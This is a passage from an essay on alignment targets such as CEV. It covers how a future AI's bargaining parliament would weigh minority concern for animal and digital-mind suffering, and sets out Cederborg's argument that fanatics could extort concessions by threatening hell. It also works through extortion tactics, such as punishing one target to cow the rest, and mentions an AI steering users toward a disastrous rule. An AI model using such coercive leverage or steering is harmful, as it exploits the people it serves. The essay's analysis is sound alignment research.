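| Every planet stays empty | 1 and 0 | No forests | 1 and 0 |

With the same tenth of the votes, the objectors can get everything or nothing, depending on what happens without a deal, because whoever is content with that outcome has no reason to compromise. This helps the objectors if the AI prevents people from planting until everyone agrees, but leaves them no chance if the AI stands aside. For animals already living wild on Earth, it helps the people who love wilderness, because without a deal those animals go on living and dying as they do now.

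The LessWrong post *Gains from trade* explains that when two parties trade goods, the baseline is clear because each can keep what it brought if they don't agree. An AI that is about to decide the whole future has no equally clear baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including doing nothing and the worst outcome for each party, even though the two worst outcomes can't happen at once.

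Another of their candidates is the random-dictator baseline, the lottery in the table's second row. It fits the parliament well, because delegates who failed to agree would each vote for their own favourite and leave the outcome to chance. It cuts the share of planets with robots from a third to less than a sixth, even though it looks fair. The objectors' small numbers now count against them in both the weights and the baseline. In Tomasik's version, power affects only the baseline and both sides have equal weights, so the objectors would get robots on 24% of the planets. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky rejects the random-dictator baseline because he accepts Thomas Cederborg's argument that it gives far too much power to people who want to harm others.

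Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is a worse guide for one uncertain person than at least one version of adding up, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut. A person who is unsure of their own values may be content to maximise a total. A minority has more reason to favour bargaining, because its members expect to lose when the AI adds everything up and want a rule that gives them something.

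### What a minority could expect

Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, uses an imagined future to show how much trade could achieve. Most people in it want a pleasant world of a familiar kind, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

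The same could be true of two groups that share a place. Moorhouse and MacAskill call moral views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society whose members are blissful and wise. Even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority that did care could bargain for much better treatment of them, provided that this took few resources.

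That proviso matters more for smaller minorities. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for groups as small as one person in a million. A group that owned a millionth of everything could pay to change the whole future only if the change cost the other owners at most about a millionth of what they had. Sparing digital minds might be that cheap if it took only a few lines of code, but replacing every wild animal with a robot would surely cost more.

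Moorhouse and MacAskill are also pessimistic about trade between people who always want more. If two groups each think twice the resources are twice as good, and want to use them in their own very particular ways, neither gains much by sharing. Superficial similarity doesn't help, since two people who care above all about worship, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

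This matters less to suffering-focused people than it might seem, because they mostly want to prevent something, and that is often compatible with what others want to build. A galaxy full of blissful minds in which nobody is ever in agony could satisfy both somebody who wants as much happiness as possible and somebody who wants no agony. How much of the galaxy the second person can change then depends on how much they must give up to prevent the agony. In the invented figures below, the group again has five regions to trade, and owners accept compensation exactly equal to their loss.

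| What the group asks of an owner | Average cost to the owner, in regions | Other people's regions it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Create no minds in order to torture them | 0.001 | All 95, for about 0.1 of a region |
| Keep no animals in factory farms | 0.01 | All 95, for about 1 region |
| Have no real predators and prey | 0.2 | 25 |
| Have no life that can suffer at all | 0.9 | 5 or 6 |

People with narrow objections gain the most from compromise, because others have to give up so little to satisfy them. In the last row, the group gives up five regions to have five or six emptied, so it gains little or nothing from the trade. Pluralists are well placed to bargain, since they value other things and can give some of those up. Someone with a weighted view can accept almost any deal that lowers total suffering without losing too much happiness.

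On the absolute view, only suffering counts, so whether a deal is acceptable depends on what would happen without it. If people will settle the galaxy anyway, a person with this view should accept a deal that makes the settlements less miserable. If nobody will settle the galaxy without a deal, every settlement that contains some suffering makes things worse, and no payment can make up for that. Even control of other galaxies would not compensate this person, whose only use for them would be to keep them empty.

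Some people may also reject partial victories. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks that a happy brain twice as large is four times as valuable, and who would therefore rather have a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe than be sure of getting half. Similarly, someone who considers all futures that contain a tortured life equally unacceptable would prefer a small chance of preventing all torture to a guarantee of preventing 60% of it, which would gain them nothing. The threshold view doesn't require this attitude, because one can believe that no amount of happiness makes up for a tortured life and still think two such lives are worse than one.

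It is unclear whether a minority should bargain early or late. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people today would be satisfied with a guaranteed comfortable life and might gladly give up distant galaxies for it. Once they are very rich, they may want every galaxy they can get. But Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, and warns against settling for too little while the movement is small. He compares the movement to a start-up whose founders have to decide whether to sell now or wait for a better offer, and mentions that Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google and was worth less than that two years later. Extrapolation would partly remove this dilemma, because the AI would count the support the minority would have after reflection.

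Trade also depends on who takes part. If a handful of people control the future, Moorhouse and MacAskill think the right moral views are less likely to be represented among them. A majority could also ban a deal it disliked. And if people can threaten to cause suffering unless others give in to their demands, they could undo most of the benefits of trade.

### Should the advocates have to pay?

A deal to stop the worst cruelty could take very few resources. If one person in a million wants to create and torture minds, and everybody owns an equal share, these people together own 0.0001 of a region. If torture is half of what they want from their share, doubling the share could compensate them for giving up torture. Many people would find this compensation outrageous, however small.

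On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends making people spend their influence in this way. He supposes that a vegan minority strongly wants to protect animals and the rest of humanity doesn't care. The minority would probably get its way, so the only dispute is whether it should have to use up some of its negotiating strength to do so. The vegans might think it more just to build the protection in from the start, but other people might not, and the programmers have no particular reason to listen to the vegans over anyone else. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is fair to make the vegans spend that strength, and that this helps prevent a fight over who rules the world.

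Animal advocates may underrate this argument. Nearly everyone with a moral cause believes it is more than a personal taste. People who want the universe full of happy lives think they are speaking for trillions who will otherwise never exist. Lovers of wilderness may believe that wild nature has value regardless of who enjoys it. If animal advocates could protect animals without giving anything up, these people would ask for the same privilege, and the AI would again have to choose between incompatible demands.

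The reply is that the harm is done to the animals, whatever the advocates prefer. If a man beats his dog, we don't think his neighbours should have to pay him to stop, and it would be odd to call that fair because some people don't care about dogs. Making the advocates give something up to protect the animals also leaves them with less of everything else they want, while people who care only about themselves keep their whole share. The advocates have to speak for the animals only because the designers left the animals out of the extrapolation base. If the AI counted a deer's wishes, the deer could use its own influence to avoid being eaten.

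Yudkowsky recognises a similar point when the victims are artificial people. In his story of the "selfish bastards" who want slaves, he says that fairness to the 90% can't be the overriding concern, because "what about being fair to the artificial people who are being hurt?" He gives the AI's builders a chance to reject the whole plan, rather than telling the objectors to outbid the slave owners. It is hard to see why a deer that can suffer should be owed less protection than the artificial people, unless its suffering matters less.

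The objection to payment also applies to compromises the advocates make, because if the animals' interests don't belong to them, they have no right to bargain those interests away. Tomasik has serious doubts about settling space, but he is willing to let others do it because they care about it a lot, and he hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against suffering. A creature that later suffered on a distant planet could reasonably ask who had authorised him to make that offer. Ord notes that a moral trade is sure to improve things only by the standards of the people who make it, so others may think it makes the world worse.

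Yudkowsky's argument shows that the advocates have no special claim against other people who disagree with them. It doesn't show that the result is fair to the animals, because they are not parties to the agreement. Tomasik says more bluntly that in any compromise people with more power get more of what they want, whatever we think of it. In his example, a farmer believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. The opponents of slavery are far more powerful, so a compromise would be over 99% against slavery, but the opponents might still give the farmer a couple of shirts in return for listening to them.

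An advocate who has to choose between paying and letting the animals suffer has a fairly clear reason to pay. If giving up a tenth of a region would prevent every case of torture, refusing on principle would protect the advocate's sense of justice while leaving the victims to suffer. It is harder to judge what the payments would encourage. Ord worries that someone indifferent to animals could start eating meat just to be paid to stop. He doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. But they would have to notice in time, and people who put suffering first would find it especially hard to stop paying.

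## Threats against those who most fear suffering

In the imaginary parliament, the other delegates concede more to a small party the worse they would fare if it won the lottery. A party that wanted them all tortured could therefore get far more out of them than one that wanted every planet left empty.

Thomas Cederborg described this problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), which is about the version of CEV that settles disagreements through such a parliament. He assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, so nothing in his example depends on a technical mistake. A tiny number of people believe that everybody else is a heretic and that heretics deserve the worst punishment possible. They aren't bluffing, since they sincerely think that an AI that let heretics off would be an unethical AI. The bargaining goes like this:

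1. The fanatics' delegates believe that even a few votes give the maximum punishment some chance of happening, so they will vote for it unless they get a better offer.
2. The heretics' delegates believe this too, and are desperate to prevent it.
3. The fanatics would happily exchange a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
4. Most of the heretics' delegates therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment, which is the best they think they can get.

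There is almost no limit to how horrible the lesser punishment can be, provided the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years. With 8 billion heretics, there are 8 × 10^24 victims, none of whom had a delegate.

Such a bargain seems to harm a heretic very little on the parliament's scale. Suppose the heretic values a good future at 1, the lesser punishment at −100 and the maximum punishment at −1,000,000. The difference between the good future and the lesser punishment is about 0.01 per cent of the range, so the heretic seems almost indifferent between them.

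Since the lottery is imaginary, the heretics also give something up to avoid an outcome that was never going to happen. If they had all voted for the same ordinary future, the fanatics would have lost.

### The arithmetic of giving in

In his 2023 note on Arbital, directly below the passage that tells animal advocates they can rely on a parliament, Yudkowsky explains why he accepts Cederborg's point. People's preferences often have "negative skew", which means that resources that could make things better for someone by 1 could make them worse by 100. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. To everyone else, the lottery is worth

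0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

The fanatics can demand all the resources in return for not creating a hell, because those who most fear suffering would do slightly better by accepting a future worth nothing to them than by refusing. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can't reliably notice this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The same calculation works for other figures. Let p be the fanatics' share of the population, g the value of a good future and h the harm done by the hell. Let k be the weight someone gives to suffering, so that k = 10 means ten times the usual weight. That person values the lottery at

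(1 − p) × g − p × k × h.

They would rather surrender everything once this falls below zero, which happens when

p > g / (g + k × h).

The table gives the share of fanatics at which this happens if a good future is worth 1. The percentages are rounded.

| Harm done by the hell | Usual weight on suffering | Ten times the weight | A hundred times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
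| 10 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

If the hell has a harm of 100, it takes about 80 million fanatics among 8 billion people to make an ordinary person surrender everything. For someone who gives suffering ten times the usual weight, 8 million are enough. A single fanatic is enough on the absolute view, where g is 0, and on the lexical view.

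So the people who weigh suffering most heavily give in first, and the fanatics may not need to bargain with anyone else. Suppose 0.5% of people are fanatics and 10% give suffering ten times the usual weight. Everyone except the fanatics values any ordinary future at 1, and the hell has a harm of 100. Most people value the lottery at 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so they refuse to surrender the whole future. The suffering-focused value it at 0.995 − 5 = −4.005, so they would surrender it.

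The fanatics could then offer the suffering-focused a private deal. If the suffering-focused vote to give the fanatics control of everything, the fanatics will torture nobody and stop voting for hell. The fanatics' chance of winning rises from 0.5% to 10.5%, though for a smaller prize. The suffering-focused and everybody else now value the lottery at 0.895. Most people gain 0.4 without giving up any votes, while the suffering-focused have no votes left to trade on behalf of animals.

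Suffering-focused people are less able to put the same pressure on others. Somebody with the absolute view might use total power to empty the universe, which most people would hate. But if an empty universe is worth 0 to most people, h is 0 and the formula gives a threshold of 100%. Under the lottery, people gain bargaining power by wanting to do something worse than nothing, so a torturer has much more of it than someone who merely wants there to be no victims.

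The parliament could also change who speaks for the victims. In the comments on his post, Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists. Todd opposes the suffering of any sentient being. Jeff says he does too, but he really wants other people to have the right morality. When he learns that most of them would keep eating meat even after full reflection, he wants them punished. Nobody can tell the two men apart in an ordinary political argument, but the parliament would give one Jeff more power than a large number of Todds. Cederborg adds that such vindictiveness doesn't seem common in today's animal-rights movements.

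### Would anybody still want a hell?

Extrapolation might change the fanatics' wishes before the bargaining began. One commenter on Cederborg's post guesses that no human would still want eternal torture for others after reflection, because those who advocate it are confused. That seems plausible for people whose wish depends on a factual mistake about what a god commands, but less so for people who enjoy cruelty or believe in retribution for its own sake. Cederborg replies that the parliament would favour whoever was most determined to hurt others even if nobody in it was religious.

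The commenter also expects true fanatics to be too rare to matter, and suggests that minds designed for happiness, unlike evolved minds, might be capable of about as much joy as misery. If so, a hell would be about as bad as a heaven is good. Making an ordinary person surrender everything would then take half the population, while 9% would be enough for someone who gives suffering ten times the usual weight.

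In a lottery, the risks from different fanatical groups add up, even if each group is rare. If twenty sects each contained 0.05% of humanity and each wanted to torture everyone outside the sect, almost everybody would have a 1% chance of being tortured. In Yudkowsky's comparison of kind wishes to a laser, by contrast, different fanatics cancel each other out. His original coherence requirement would do much better here, because no sect could find broad agreement for its plan and nearly everyone would strongly oppose it.

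Another objection is that there may be a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If the lesser punishment is already close to that limit, the heretics gain little by accepting it. Cederborg answers that the lesser punishment uses only horrors that a human can comprehend, while a superintelligent AI could invent the maximum punishment without that restriction. This is a reasonable guess about what an AI could invent, but it doesn't establish that humans have preferences between horrors nobody can comprehend.

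The argument also requires that the fanatics be willing to settle for less. If every gain for the fanatics were an equal loss for the heretics, the two sides would have nothing to trade. The fanatics would vote for hell, the heretics would vote for something else, and hell would lose. The most dangerous fanatic is therefore one who wants the maximum punishment but would be nearly as pleased with a milder one, or with the resources of a few galaxies. Cederborg gives the example of a person who wants everyone else punished but will accept extra resources instead, and who gets more resources the more severe the punishment he wants.

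Fanatics could also divide their victims. In another of Cederborg's variations, they propose to spare any heretic who converts and torment those who won't. Heretics who are willing to convert can protect themselves only by voting for the torment of the others.

### Threats made for gain

Cederborg's fanatics would want their hell even if nobody offered them anything to give it up, but an extortionist wouldn't. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and would destroy all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. She doesn't want Bob to be poor, and if he refuses, pressing the button will only make her poorer too.

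An AI that worked out what Alice really wanted should be able to tell if she was bluffing. But Alice might change what she wants. In a summary for Forethought, MacAskill warns that groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things others regard as bad unless they hand over resources. Someone who made themselves eager to run a hell before the AI extrapolated their volition might look just like one of the fanatics. The AI would have to consider whether their earlier self would have approved of the change.

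Extortion becomes easier once groups control resources of their own. In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. She can do this without going near him, because he cares about suffering wherever it happens and she can cause it on her own land.

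Moorhouse and MacAskill think that threatening to cause harm usually gives more leverage, for the same resources, than threatening to destroy or withhold something good. They also estimate what happens if people carry out their threats. Suppose this takes 1% of all resources. If good and bad things count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of what it could have been. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. This is the same calculation as Yudkowsky's, except that here the suffering actually happens.

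People with the best values may do badly even if nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such people are less likely to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do. A suffering-focused group with five regions out of a hundred might have to give up all five to prevent cruelty that its neighbours had planned only to extract concessions. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats in much depth. Little public writing about threats exists, partly because people worry that learning about them makes some readers more likely to try them.

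The obvious defence is never to give in. If Alice knows for certain that Bob won't pay, she gains nothing by threatening him. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* points out that this defence works less well when there are many targets. An extortionist with twenty targets might be glad if one resisted, because punishing that one would frighten the other nineteen into full compliance. With the sums from the earlier example, Alice would spend $500 on ruining one Bob and collect $19,000 from the rest, 38 times what she spent. This fits one condition for successful extortion in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, that the threatener can gain a lot compared with what they can lose.

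If all twenty refused, punishing them would use up her entire $10,000 and earn her nothing. So the defence depends on solidarity, which is hard to maintain when the group's members weigh suffering differently, because whoever cares most about the victims will be the most tempted to pay. Refusing may also mean letting some minds be tortured now so that fewer people make threats later, which will be very hard for anyone who believes that a single tortured life outweighs any amount of good.

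Refusing to bargain doesn't deter sincere fanatics, because they aren't making the threat to win concessions. If the lottery were real, the 1% would vote for hell whatever the others did, and refusing to bargain would leave everyone with a 1% chance of hell.

An AI could ban extortion, as many legal systems ban blackmail. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be simple. Existing laws still leave room for threats that destroy a lot of value, which suggests that threats are hard to define objectively, and rival groups might not all agree to a stricter law or keep to it. Suppose Hugo offers to leave the wolves out of his wilderness in exchange for half a region. This is moral trade if he had always wanted wolves, but extortion if he added them to the plan because he knew Ruth would give up land to have them removed. An AI that understood Hugo's motives could tell which it was, but people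 would still have to agree that it should make this distinction.

### Changing what happens without a deal

Yudkowsky's remedy is to avoid starting from a random dictator, but some of the alternatives are no better. If the disagreement baseline is the worst outcome for each side, the Nash formula from the last section gives the same result. Suppose the fanatics have a weight of 0.01, everyone else has a weight of 0.99, and each side wants exactly what the other fears. The bargain is then a 1% chance of hell, or something equally bad, which is again worth −0.01 to everyone else. This is proportional, since 1% of the people get 1% of what they want, but it is disastrous because they want something so terrible.

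A baseline in which nobody builds the AI is safer, since the fanatics couldn't run a hell without it. But if the AI may act only when it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it, the fanatics get a veto. Two people from rival faiths, each of whom thinks the world gets worse whenever an unbeliever's life gets better, could block every improvement to anyone's life. A softer rule might ignore such complaints, but somebody would have to decide which ones to ignore. The no-AI baseline would remove the threat of a new hell, but it wouldn't help today's animals.

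The builders could also drop the lottery and tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. One per cent of the population would then have little power to frighten anyone. Cederborg objects that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything it wanted to everyone else. The example in which 51% of people have the other 49% hurt comes from his 2025 post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. A suffering-focused tenth of the population would escape the fanatics' threats but would depend on the majority's goodwill.

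A majority vote might also leave the fanatics with some power. If two parties each had 49.5% of the votes and the fanatics had the remaining 1%, the fanatics could decide who won, as the ten opponents of the forests did when they traded their votes. One of the large parties might let the fanatics punish some unpopular group in return for their support.

In the discussion of the 2025 post, Cederborg argues that leaving the choice of rule to a clever, obedient AI can't work unless somebody has already defined what makes a rule bad. Without such a definition, the AI could steer its users towards a disastrous rule and have no way of noticing. He may overstate how little a good assistant could help, since it could at least do the sums for each rule and show people the results. But the fault in the parliament can be explained with a single subtraction, and by his account it still went unnoticed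 for years.

### Ignoring hostile wishes

Cederborg's own remedy changes which wishes enter the bargaining. Under the modified rule in his 2023 post, the AI takes account of a preference about Steve only if at least one of two things is true:

- The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same applies to every other individual whose wishes the AI consults. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve isn't concern for his well-being in any ordinary sense, and he wouldn't approve of it, so the AI ignores it. His delegate no longer has to fear the maximum punishment, and so has no reason to vote for the lesser one. Steve gets no special treatment, because everyone has this protection.

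The rule still lets some wishes about other people count, such as Ruth's wish for Steve to be free of pain. But Cederborg thinks that no version of CEV can include such a rule, because in CEV billions of other people determine which wishes about Steve the AI adopts. He considers the rule, or something like it, necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient, and accepts that there will be many borderline cases. For example, an inquisitor who wants to burn Steve to save his soul might claim to be acting out of concern for Steve's well-being.

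Newly created minds are harder to protect. The rule covers the torment of the 10^15 minds in Cederborg's illustration if the fanatics want it as a way of hurting Steve. But if someone wants to create and torture minds for their own amusement, the rule doesn't block it, because that preference isn't about Steve or anyone else the AI consults.

That rule could free most of humanity from this kind of pressure but not the suffering-focused, who care most about the new victims. Most people would no longer have to fear for themselves, and might think the torture of strangers in a distant computer about as bad as an ordinary future is good. They would surrender everything only if half the population wanted the torture. Someone who thought it a hundred times as bad, and gave suffering ten times the usual weight, would surrender if 0.1% wanted it.

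The designers could extend the rule to possible minds, so that a wish about a mind that doesn't exist yet counts only if it shows concern for that mind's well-being. The rule's other condition would not apply, because a mind that doesn't exist can't approve of anything. The extended rule would exclude the wish to create victims, but also a farmer's wish for a daughter to inherit the farm, if the farmer is thinking mainly of the farm. Many people have children for similar reasons. It might be better for the AI to ignore only wishes that a new mind should suffer, although that would do nothing about people who don't care whether it suffers.

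If the extended rule let new minds give approval once they existed, their designers could exploit it. For example, Cederborg describes OldSteve, a miserable copy who believes he has a duty to exist. OldSteve approves of everything his creator wants for him, so his creator's wish to keep him in that condition would satisfy the rule.

Whether the AI should count a wish also depends on whom it decides the wish is about. Ruth doesn't want Hugo to run any wilderness where animals suffer. If her wish is about the deer, it is clearly concern for their well-being, and the AI should count it. If it is about Hugo, it isn't concern for his well-being and he doesn't approve of it, so the AI should ignore it, along with the fanatics' wish to see him burn.
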